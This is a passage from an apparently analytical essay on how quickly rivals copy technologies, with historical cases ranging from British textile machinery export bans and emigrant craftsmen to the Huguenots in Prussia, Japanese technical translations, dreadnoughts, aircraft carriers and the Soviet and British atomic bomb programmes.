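These figures are also a weak guide to states. The surveyed firms could buy from the same suppliers, hire each other's engineers and recruit from the same universities. A government that wants to copy a foreign weapon may first have to create the equivalent of those suppliers, and the 70% figure leaves out the time that takes. A government can also steal the plans or spend far more than a copy could earn, which the firms in the 1981 study did not do. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles were among the products with very high duplication costs in the 1980s, even for firms with American suppliers and despite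 weak patents, presumably because they were so complex. Some scholars argue that weapons have become harder to copy over time.

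## British textile machinery and emigrant craftsmen

From 1695 to 1843, Britain tried to protect its lead in manufacturing by banning the export of certain machines. For about a century of that period, it was also a crime to recruit British craftsmen for work abroad. The bans often failed. France had the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once, within about seven years of its invention. The United States had Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame running 21 years after he patented it. People who knew the English industry at first hand introduced both machines.

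### The bans

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eleven acts passed between 1695 and 1799 on machinery exports and the emigration of craftsmen, including one that relaxed an earlier ban. The first covered frames for knitting stockings. In 1719, after the Scottish financier John Law had lured English watchmakers and ironworkers to France, Parliament made it a crime to recruit craftsmen for foreign employers, punishable by a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. Around 1750 Parliament raised the penalty to £500 for each worker and a year in prison. A craftsman already abroad who did not return within six months of a warning from a British diplomat lost his property and his right to inherit in Britain.

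Parliament extended the export ban to cotton and linen equipment in 1774, and to models and plans of textile machines in 1781. In 1785 and 1786 it added tools for the metal trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. By 1799 it was also an offence to recruit a coal miner to work abroad. In a chapter he added to *The Wealth of Nations* in 1784, Adam Smith described the earlier penalties and complained that they sacrificed the liberty of craftsmen to the interests of merchants and manufacturers.

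The Board of Trade, the government committee responsible for commerce, coordinated enforcement but depended on customs officers to spot spinners among the passengers and machine parts among the cargo. Samuel Mearbeck, an emigrant cutler, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath. He quoted the satirist Samuel Butler to the effect that the man who demands an oath is responsible for it, and they laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy found few documented cases of craftsmen lying under oath, but those who lied successfully had little reason to leave a record.

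Machines were also smuggled out of Britain, though they were harder to hide than skills. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that draws on *Damming the Flood*, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it. If an insurer would take the risk, the ban worked more like a tax on the buyer than a barrier. Jeremy judges that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

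In 1824 Parliament repealed the ban on emigration but kept the one on exporting machinery, so a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine there that his former employer could not legally ship. From 1825 the Board of Trade handled applications to export particular machines, and its records of them run until 1843, when Parliament repealed the machinery ban as well. Many industrialists had disliked the policy because it lost them foreign customers and, they feared, would push other countries to develop their own machinery, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*.

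The bans may well have discouraged some craftsmen from emigrating and raised the price of smuggled machines. It is hard to say how much they delayed the spread of British methods, because no one can observe how fast those methods would have spread without the bans.

### John Holker in France

John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester in 1719, supported the Jacobite campaign to restore the exiled Stuart kings and ended up in France after its defeat in 1746. According to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history page from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites, he worked for the French government for several decades. His patrons were Daniel-Charles Trudaine, who directed the Bureau de Commerce, and later Trudaine's son. Holker found out how English industries worked, obtained samples of products, tools and minerals, and enticed experienced English workmen to France.

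John Holker combined several ways of transferring technology to a rival. Cloth samples showed French manufacturers what to aim for, the right tools saved them from guessing at the equipment, and the workmen knew what to do when the cloth came out wrong. Around 1752 he set up a cotton works at Rouen with English workers, who trained French ones.

Holker brought over a mixture of old and new methods, so no single lag describes his work. The easiest part to date is the jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in about 1764 and Holker's son is usually credited with bringing to France in about 1771. It was a small hand-powered machine that a competent carpenter could build, which must have helped the transfer.

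By about 1790, on common estimates, Britain had some 20,000 spinning jennies and France fewer than a thousand. One explanation is that French spinners earned so little that a machine to replace them hardly paid for itself. If so, British secrecy had little to do with the gap, and the French could have had many more jennies if they had wanted them.

### Samuel Slater in Rhode Island

American manufacturers tried to get British spinning machines without the people who ran them, and mostly failed. In one often-told case from 1783, a shipper dismantled several spinning machines and a carding machine, which straightens cotton fibres before spinning, and sent them to Philadelphia in casks marked as crockery. Nobody there could put them together, and a few years later a buyer shipped them back to England. In 1786 the Massachusetts legislature paid two Scottish brothers to build models of spinning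 machinery, which it displayed for anyone to copy. Moses Brown, a merchant in Providence, Rhode Island, bought machines derived from these models, but his workers could not make good yarn with them.

Someone who received a machine in a crate still had to learn the order of assembly, the right speed for each part and how to prepare the cotton. A water frame stretches the fibres by passing them between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before. If the rollers are too far apart for the length of the fibres, the thread comes out uneven, and if they are too close, the fibres snap. A skilled operator judged the spacing partly by how the thread looked and felt. A drawing might give the spacing used in one English mill, but the Americans were using different cotton, which could need a different spacing.

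Samuel Slater learned cotton spinning on the job. At 14 he became an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Arkwright's who ran cotton mills in Derbyshire. He worked there for more than six years and rose to overseer. He left England in September 1789, reportedly posing as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. He soon heard that Moses Brown wanted someone who could run spinning machinery, and he reached Rhode Island in January 1790.

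Slater rejected most of Brown's machines and rebuilt the rest on Arkwright's pattern. Local craftsmen helped him, including the Wilkinsons, a family of ironworkers who made metal parts. The carding machine clumped the cotton at first, and Slater had to work out that its wire teeth were set at the wrong angle. The mill at Pawtucket spun its first yarn by water power in December 1790.

Arkwright had patented his frame in 1769 and opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so Rhode Island was about 20 years behind. But Slater had a mill working only eleven months after he arrived. The rest of the lag was the wait for someone like him to come and someone like Brown to hire him. Part of that wait was unrelated to secrecy, because the United States became independent only in 1783, and before that its merchants had little reason to compete with British cloth.

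The Wilkinsons were as important to this story as Slater. Without people who could forge spindles and cut rollers to his instructions, Slater could have described an Arkwright frame to Brown but not built one. They were part of what Cohen and Levinthal would call Brown's absorptive capacity, although he did not employ them.

British textile technology also reached the United States through channels other than Slater. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* examines the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820 and finds that entrepreneurs there adopted only parts of the new technology. Their choices and timing depended on the market, technical constraints, and efforts by governments and private groups to help or hinder the transfer.

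### What the Huguenots brought to Prussia

Stories about Holker and Slater can't show how much migrants usually contribute, because historians remember the ones who succeeded. A better test is to compare many places that received different numbers of migrants for reasons unrelated to their industries' prospects.

*Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014) studies the Huguenots, French Protestants who fled after Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685. Some 16,000 to 20,000 settled in Brandenburg-Prussia, which had about 1.5 million people. They were mostly townspeople and more skilled than the locals. They brought looms for knitting stockings, methods of dyeing and printing cloth, and silk spinning.

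Hornung combined the Prussian government's lists of Huguenots living in each town in 1700 with an 1802 survey of all 750 textile workshops large enough to sell beyond local customers. Among workshops using the same amount of labor, looms and materials, each additional percentage point in a town's Huguenot share in 1700 was associated with about 1.5% more output in 1802. Huguenots averaged 5.8% of the population in towns that took them in, which implies roughly 9% more output.

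The Prussian authorities might have sent Huguenots to towns that were already promising. Hornung therefore made a second estimate using only the part of the settlement that he could predict from each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War, which were largely due to plague. Officials tended to send refugees to depopulated towns, and he found that the losses were unrelated to a town's prosperity before the war. The result was close to his first estimate. But he had data on losses for only 71 towns, and the losses predicted the settlement too weakly to meet the usual statistical standard. They predicted the number of Huguenot textile workers well enough, and an estimate using that number also gave similar results.

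The Huguenots also received loans, free use of abandoned houses and years of exemption from most taxes, so a town that took them in got public money along with their skills. The aid alone seems unlikely to have still raised productivity a century later, though Hornung's data can't rule it out.

Huguenot skills spread slowly in Prussia. Its rulers paid the refugees to set up large workshops, many of which closed soon after the subsidies ended because few Prussians could afford their luxury goods. But the contracts often required the owners to train local apprentices, and smaller craftsmen bought or leased the failed workshops' equipment and did better with it. Hostility from other Prussians and the refugees' separate communities probably slowed the spread of their skills further.

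### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

The second large study is about chemistry. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Over the next eight years German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) asked whether these 26 people changed what American chemists invented. They looked at 166 technical classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held American patents. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these classes, and only other German chemists had patented in the remaining 106. They compared how the number of patents by American inventors changed in each group of classes after 1933, leaving out the émigrés' own patents.

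Annual patents by Americans rose from 149 to 287 per class in the émigrés' fields, and from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for the age of each field and some other differences, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés' arrival raised American patenting in their fields by 31%. Patenting in the two groups of fields had moved in parallel before 1933, and the gap was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

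The émigrés could have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning for the American market, and found an increase of 71%. They think the true effect may be larger than 31% because American universities tended to accept Jewish chemists in fields where American research was weak. The size of the effect is still uncertain, given the gap between the two estimates. When the researchers allowed each field to follow its own earlier trend, the year-by-year estimates became much less precise, and many were no longer statistically significant.

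Inventors who already held patents in these fields did not become more productive, and may have become slightly less so. Most of the growth came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields, and about three quarters of the extra newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Some of them would have had successful careers anyway, but they went on patenting mainly in the émigrés' fields.

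Other migrations have had different effects. Moser and colleagues cite a study of mathematicians who left the Soviet Union after its collapse, which found that Americans already working in their fields published less, possibly because the two groups were competing for the same journal space. Patents also leave out much of what émigrés contributed. The émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb rarely patented anything, and governments classified much of their work. At least 34 younger German chemists also moved to the United States, in addition to the 26 professors, so the effect of each professor is smaller than it looks.

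Both studies measure how much an industry or a research field gained over decades, which is closer to intensity of use than to the date of the first working copy, so neither measures a lag in years. Slater's mill took less than a year, but the Prussian gains lasted a century and the American gains took twenty years to peak, because both depended on new people learning the trade.

### Translated books in Japan

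Migrants also pass on what they read. *Immigrant Communities and Knowledge Spillovers*, a study of Danish settlers in the United States, found that information was the most important channel. It traced this information through settlers who had spent time back in Denmark and through Danish-language newspapers.

*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) bases its case for the importance of documents mainly on Japan. Its search of library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages found that in 1870, 84% of them were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese started from a similarly low base, but by 1890 it had more technical books than any language except English and French.

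The Japanese government paid for most of this. At first, translators could not put Western manuals into Japanese because the language had no words for many of the machines and processes. No publisher had much reason to invent a vocabulary that its competitors would use for free, so the state produced technical dictionaries and subsidised translations. About 74% of the translators were government employees.

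Japan opened to trade in 1858 and changed its government in 1868, but in 1883 about 80% of its exports were still raw materials and other primary products. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled to around 60%. Juhász and colleagues argue that this shift came too late and too suddenly for the earlier reforms to explain it, and that it came just after the translations.

They also tested whether industries with more to learn from British technology grew faster. For each industry, they measured how closely the wording of English technical manuals matched the wording of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The match was close for cotton textiles but not for charcoal-making. Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries with a match one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared in Japan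 only after technical books became available there. It was weaker in countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and on average it did not appear elsewhere.

This is good evidence that something in the 1880s let Japan use British technology, but weaker evidence that the books did. Juhász and colleagues do not show that industries with more translated books grew faster, and anything else that reached Japan at the same time and helped mechanised industries would produce the same pattern. The Osaka Spinning Company, whose success set off a boom in Japanese cotton mills, opened in 1883 with machinery from Lancashire, which Britain had allowed its manufacturers to export for forty years. Its chief engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, had learned the business by working in a Lancashire mill. Juhász and colleagues claim only that access to written technical knowledge may have been necessary,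 not that it was sufficient.

Still, one engineer could not have trained a whole country, and Japanese mills nearly caught up with British ones. Juhász and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that Japan had no modern spinning and weaving mills in 1870, but that by 1910 its mills got 96% to 98% as much output from their equipment as British mills did. The figures for Chinese mills were 79% and 66%.

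### People or documents

Slater and the Osaka company copied the same industry almost a century apart. In 1790 hardly anything in print explained how to run a spinning mill. By 1851 an American manual described the dimensions of the building, the gearing that distributed power, and the operation and maintenance of every machine. Engineers had also standardised the machines by then, and manufacturers sold complete sets. A follower could therefore buy much of what Slater had carried in his head, either in books or built into the equipment.

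The age of the technology seems to matter most. When a technology is new, most of the know-how is still tacit, so a rival who wants it quickly needs some of the people who have it, as the Soviet Union did when it took German rocket specialists after 1945 and as AI laboratories do when they hire each other's researchers. Once the methods have settled, documents can convey more of the know-how and reach thousands of readers, but by then the leader has usually moved on to something newer.

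Both channels also depend on how well the follower can use what it receives. Pawtucket had ironworkers and a merchant with money, and it caught up with Arkwright's 1771 mill within a year of the arrival of a man who had worked in a similar one. Prussia received thousands of skilled refugees, but it had few customers for their products and took generations to gain much from them. Japan had to create a technical vocabulary before its entrepreneurs could read the manuals. A government trying to protect a lead can, at least in principle, restrict the movement of its own craftsmen and documents, but it can do very little about how prepared its rivals are.

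## Battleships and aircraft carriers

In December 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every other battleship afloat. Germany had a comparable ship less than three years later. The British navy also had the first aircraft carrier, but carriers have spread much more slowly. More than a century later, very few navies have learned to fight with carriers in groups.

### What HMS Dreadnought changed

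Battleships before the Dreadnought carried a few big guns and many smaller ones. The German battleship Deutschland, commissioned four months before the Dreadnought, had four 28 cm guns, fourteen 17 cm guns and a top speed of 18 knots. The Dreadnought had ten 30.5 cm guns and could reach 21 knots. It was also the first large warship with steam turbines instead of piston engines. In a turbine, steam spins a set of blades.

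Battles were moving to longer ranges, where only the biggest guns were much use. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, and at a distance they struggled to tell apart the splashes from guns of different sizes. On a ship whose heavy guns were all the same size, one officer could aim them all together. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli credit such a ship with the firepower of two or three older battleships.

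The idea behind the Dreadnought was already public. The Italian naval engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had proposed a ship with only the largest guns in the 1903 edition of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a widely read reference book. The military analyst Robert Farley argues in the magazine The Diplomat that Japan and the United States had the idea before Britain but built more slowly. Britain finished the Dreadnought 14 months after laying its keel, while the first American equivalent entered service in 1910. Britain's lead therefore came more from the speed of its shipyards than from invention.

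### The German answer

German naval yards knew about the all-big-gun concept by 1903 but kept developing older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that more expensive ships would break up the political coalition that paid for his fleet. He gave way in 1906, when parliament approved money for larger ships and for widening the Kiel Canal, which linked Germany's two coasts. Shipyards began the four battleships of the Nassau class in the summer of 1907, and the first entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Britain's Dreadnought.

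The Nassau class had twelve 28 cm guns, but it still used piston engines and was about a knot slower than the Dreadnought. Germany first put turbines in a battlecruiser in 1910 and in a battleship in 1912. Battlecruisers carried battleship guns but were faster and had thinner armour. The lag was under three years for the guns and nearly six for a battleship with turbines. Gilli and Gilli put the lag at three to five years.

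The table shows how many dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers, each navy had in service. The figures for the outbreak of war come from 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the First World War.

| Date | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| December 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| October 1909 | 7 | 1 |
| December 1911 | 14 | 9 |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 |

Britain's lead in ships grew from six in October 1909 to 12 in August 1914, but its lead in time shrank. Germany commissioned its seventh dreadnought about two years after Britain's seventh, and its seventeenth a little over a year after Britain's seventeenth. Both navies were adding ships faster, so each month of Britain's lead amounted to more ships. Germany also had to pay for an army that could face France and Russia, and it cut naval budgets as a war on land became more likely.

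### What Germany could copy

Germany could copy the arrangement of the guns from published descriptions, and it already had much of the other technology it needed. The steelmaker Krupp made 6-inch armour that stopped shells about as well as a British competitor's 8-inch plates. Krupp also made heavy guns, and Germany's chemical industry, which was stronger than Britain's, supplied better propellant.

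Turbines were harder for Germany to master, partly because Tirpitz had obstructed German research on them. He persuaded a British company to open a turbine plant in Germany but did little to pass its know-how on to German firms. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some of them better than British ones.

Germany was also behind in fire control, the instruments that gunners use to work out where to aim. Until 1910 its navy designed these for battles at around 6,000 yards, while British ships were preparing to fight at much longer ranges. German engineers developed a better instrument, and when the navy bought the best British one for comparison, the two performed about equally well. By 1915, German rangefinders were as accurate at 20,000 yards as a standard British type was at 15,000 to 16,000.

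The British and German fleets fought at Jutland in 1916. Gilli and Gilli cite 117 British hits (2.45% of shells fired) and 83 German hits (2.3%). Historians disagree about these counts, and accuracy depended on smoke and training as well as equipment. Even so, the Germans could hardly have shot this accurately with equipment a generation behind Britain's.

Farley thinks the Dreadnought was easy to copy because it recombined existing technologies. Gilli and Gilli, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, reply that it was the most complex weapon of its time, that turbines had reached warships only in the late 1890s, and that long-range fire control was still being worked out. They cite Germany's success in copying it to show that copying was easier then than it is for China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters. Both points seem right. The Dreadnought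 was difficult to build by the standards of 1906, but Germany's steel, chemical and engineering industries already gave it most of what it needed.

### Making one's own fleet obsolete

The Dreadnought also made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most to lose because it had more of them than any other country. According to 1914-1918-online, critics at the time and since have blamed Admiral Jackie Fisher, the head of the navy, for throwing away that advantage. Britain's rivals also lost money on outdated ships. Germany was still commissioning ships like the Deutschland in 1908, two years after the Dreadnought had outclassed them.

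Britain had the only dreadnoughts in the world for less than three years. It fought no major war in that time, so it never used them against an enemy that had none.

Whether Fisher made a mistake in building the Dreadnought depends on what other navies would have done otherwise. If the United States and Japan were about to build similar ships anyway, Britain's old battleships would soon have lost their value, and Fisher could decide only whether Britain went first. Britain had waited successfully before. France launched the armoured warship Gloire in 1859, and Britain launched the larger Warrior a year later.

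Blanken (2017), in *America Needs a New ‘Dreadnought Strategy’*, argues that the United States could hold back dangerous rivals by deliberately slowing some of its military research. A leader that tries this must be able to build faster than its rivals once one of them moves. Britain could do that in battleships and kept its lead in them throughout the race, although its lead in older ships no longer counted for much.

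### Aircraft carriers

Britain commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918. The United States followed in March 1922 with the Langley, a converted coal ship, and Japan in December 1922 with the Hōshō. British instructors had been training Japanese naval pilots since 1921. The United States and Japan each had a carrier about four years after Britain, slightly longer than Germany took to follow Britain with a dreadnought.

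The United States and Japan then overtook Britain in using the carrier. Horowitz (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that British officers first saw it mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for battleships. American and Japanese officers came to treat it as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. The British eventually did so too, and in November 1940, 21 aircraft from one British carrier disabled three Italian battleships at Taranto. A year later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and about 350 aircraft.

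Other countries mostly failed to build carriers or struggled to use them. Germany launched one in 1938 but never finished it. After 1945, Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and the Netherlands acquired light carriers from Britain, but none of them built a carrier fleet that could fight like the American one. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina withdrew its carrier to port after a British submarine sank an Argentine cruiser.

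A carrier crew has to launch and recover aircraft from a short, moving deck while coordinating with escorts, supply ships and submarines. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master this and failed, according to Horowitz. China long relied on other ways of countering the American navy before it started building carriers. *The Imitation Game*, by Liou, Musgrave and Daniel, doesn't treat this change as a sign of strength. In 2018 Horowitz judged that the Chinese navy was only starting to become competent after two decades of work. The United States now has about eleven large carriers and China has three. No other navy has more than two that can operate jets.

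### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes a theory of why some military innovations spread faster than others. He argues that a country needs enough money to buy or build a new weapon and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

The financial requirement depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and is lower when civilian industry already makes much of the technology, as it did with railways. The organisational requirement is high if the innovation changes what a force thinks its main job is, or threatens the status of its senior officers. The carrier did both, since it made pilots more important than the officers who commanded battleships.

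The table sets out what follows for each combination. The first three examples are Horowitz's own cases.

| Cost per unit | Reorganisation | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead of the others | Nuclear weapons |
| High | High | Very few states adopt it, while others find allies or countermeasures | Carrier warfare |
| Low | High | Newer organisations adopt it and established ones often can't | Suicide bombing by terrorist groups |
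| Low | Low | It spreads quickly and the first user gains little | None among his main cases |

The dreadnought fits the theory fairly well. It was expensive, but a navy that already had battleships could use it without changing much about how it trained or promoted its officers. About ten navies had one by the end of 1914. Brazil, which could not build such ships, bought one from a British yard and received it in 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had one. But a buyer depended on the country building its ship. In August 1914, Britain seized a dreadnought that the Ottoman Empire had bought from Brazil, just as the British yard was finishing it.

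Horowitz also expects newcomers to gain when an innovation forces established powers to start again. According to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that the dreadnought helped Germany, after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to remake or abandon. But Britain, which had the most to abandon, was the first to build one. This is compatible with Horowitz's theory because the new ship left the battleship admirals in charge. The cost of replacing a fleet and the difficulty of reorganising a navy are therefore separate obstacles, and Britain faced mainly the first.

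Few states adopted aircraft carriers, and Horowitz notes that far more countries invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them. Cost alone could explain much of this, so the best test of whether anything else mattered is a state that could afford carriers but still failed to match the American ones. Al Jundi's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* gives the example of the Soviet Union, which had the money and naval experts who had studied Germany's experience, but never built a carrier as capable as the American ones.

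### Objections

Another explanation for the Soviet case is that the Soviet Union's main rivals in Europe were within reach by land. It therefore needed carriers less than the United States, which had to project power across two oceans. Farley doubts that difficulty explains the spread of either dreadnoughts or carriers, and thinks countries often choose to spend their resources on something else. It is hard to tell whether a state is unwilling or unable to adopt a weapon unless it has clearly tried. China is a better test than most because it did try to acquire carriers, and it took a long time.

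Horowitz sorts innovations along two dimensions, but the book has only four main cases: British naval innovations, carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. That leaves about one case for each combination, so a single unusual case could make the theory look better or worse than it is. Andrea and Mauro Gilli challenged the suicide-bombing case in a 2014 article that examined terrorist groups' tactical incentives. Horowitz published a defence, and *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015) replied to it.

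A more serious problem is that nobody can easily measure how well an organisation will adapt before it tries. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about military culture can become circular if the only evidence that a navy could change is that it did. He expects forces to adapt more easily if they are younger, spend more on research and define their main task more broadly. An observer could check a force's age and research spending in advance, but would find it harder to check how broadly it defines its task.

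These indicators may not have picked out the right navies in 1918. Horowitz describes the United States and Japan as rising powers with less invested in battleships. Japan's modern navy was only about fifty years old, but the American navy was more than a century old, and a 1922 treaty allowed it as much battleship tonnage as the British navy. Britain also had a handicap that had little to do with battleships. From 1918 until the late 1930s, the Royal Air Force, a separate service with other priorities, controlled the aircraft on British carriers.

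## The atomic bomb and the missile race

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from its first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. It destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. Britain had been the only country with dreadnoughts for 34 months, even though Germany had no spies as well placed as those who described the American bomb to Moscow in 1945. In the missile race that followed, the lags ranged from a few weeks to about five years.

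### How long Americans expected to have

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that any country with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years.

Groves was counting partly on a shortage of uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). But low-grade ore is common, and a government that did not care much about cost could mine it.

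In the summer of 1949, only weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, according to *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a blog post from MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets. An American aircraft then picked up radioactive dust from the test over the Pacific, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

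### What the spies sent

Soviet espionage had its first big success in September 1941, when John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did little with it at first. The German invasion had halted Soviet nuclear research that June, and Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, reportedly suspected a Western trick to make the country waste resources, according to a book review in The Independent.

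Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and worked out that the Americans had a secret project. The New York Review of Books recounts that he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin authorised one that September.

In March 1943 spies supplied two facts that changed the direction of the Soviet bomb project. The first was that the Americans and British were planning reactors that used natural uranium. Soviet physicists had calculated that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they could not make, but they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. They looked again and almost immediately found that natural uranium would work if lumps of it were spaced through the moderator in a lattice. The second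 fact was that such a reactor makes plutonium, a man-made element that can fuel a bomb and is much easier to purify than the rare uranium-235.

The plutonium bomb needed a difficult technique called implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Several people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Moscow information about it, including Theodore Hall, a physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist who worked on the explosives. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team. His very detailed description of the bomb had reached Moscow by October 1945. Historians were still identifying spies in 2019, when The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that Oscar Seborer had passed on design information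 between 1944 and 1946.

Some of the help the Soviets received was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, which described how to make plutonium and separate uranium but left out implosion. The first printing also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the second printing, and Ord recounts that Soviet readers noticed the omission when they compared the two versions line by line.

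### How much time the spies saved

Ord gives the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom he cites, puts the saving at two years, mainly because the Soviet Union learned about plutonium from spies in March 1943 rather than from the Smyth Report in August 1945. David Holloway, who wrote the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project, believes that espionage saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). He later told the Nuclear Museum that Russia had declassified a great deal since his book came out. Documents can show what the spies sent, but the time saved can only be estimated, because it depends on how fast the project would have gone without them.

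Early knowledge of plutonium cannot have saved the Soviet project the full 29 months between those two dates. In 1943 the project had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, thought that the uranium Soviet troops seized in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. If he was right, that uranium saved roughly as much time as the lower estimates attribute to all the spying.

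The dates of the first reactors also suggest that materials set the pace. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942 and the first Soviet one on 25 December 1946, almost 49 months later. Each country then took about 32 months to reach its first bomb. So the whole lag arose before the Soviet Union had a working reactor, and having the bomb's design did not shorten it afterwards.

The American design may still have stopped the lag from growing. The Soviet team had begun its own bomb but set it aside to copy the American one, which it knew would work. It did not test its own design until September 1951. That bomb was lighter and more powerful than the copy, and it might have been ready sooner if the team had not made the copy first.

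About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's spending went on construction, mainly of factories. The main uranium site took 60% of the total and the main plutonium site 20%, while Los Alamos took 4%. Spies could tell the Soviet Union which methods worked, so it did not have to pursue as many in parallel as the Americans had. It still needed its own mines, a production reactor, and a plant to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel.

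### Britain's copy

Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, despite having better access to the American project. More than twenty members of its wartime mission worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended the partnership, and in 1947 the British government began its own project. It tested a bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the United States and three years after the Soviet Union.

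The British also decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. They had left their written records behind, so they put together a manual from memory. Fuchs helped most, because spying had given him reasons to remember the details and he had taken papers with him. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the manual saved them little work. None of the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They never found a way to stop the blocks of explosive shrinking unevenly as they cooled, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

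The British bomb ended up different from the American one. The Americans had assembled theirs on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off carrying a complete weapon and wanted to finish assembly in flight. That raised the risk of an accidental chain reaction, so they changed the core in 1950 and again in 1951. A research establishment they had planned for fewer than 400 people had grown into a programme of more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

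Britain's atomic bomb took longer partly because other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff and the country had less to spend on making plutonium. If Britain had been as determined as Stalin, it would probably have finished earlier.

### What later programmes had to relearn

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses these histories to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. It suggests that if everyone stopped designing bombs and no new generation learned the craft, the world would partly lose the ability to make them, and a later programme would have to reinvent much of the craft.

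In 1943 physicists already understood the principle of the bomb, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 18 senior scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the extra work was practical. The staff had to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, detonate every part of the shell at almost the same instant, and learn to shape plutonium, a metal first made only a few years earlier.

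The Soviet team had to do much of this again, even with Fuchs's description. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. He later said his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. They had the most trouble with the engineering, and in 1948 the government sent an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of it.

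MacKenzie's approximate dates imply that the United States took three years to go from serious work to a first bomb test, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France five each, and China about nine. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to make the implosion work. Even the fastest of the later countries took longer than the United States, whereas Mansfield's commercial imitators needed less time than the inventor on average.

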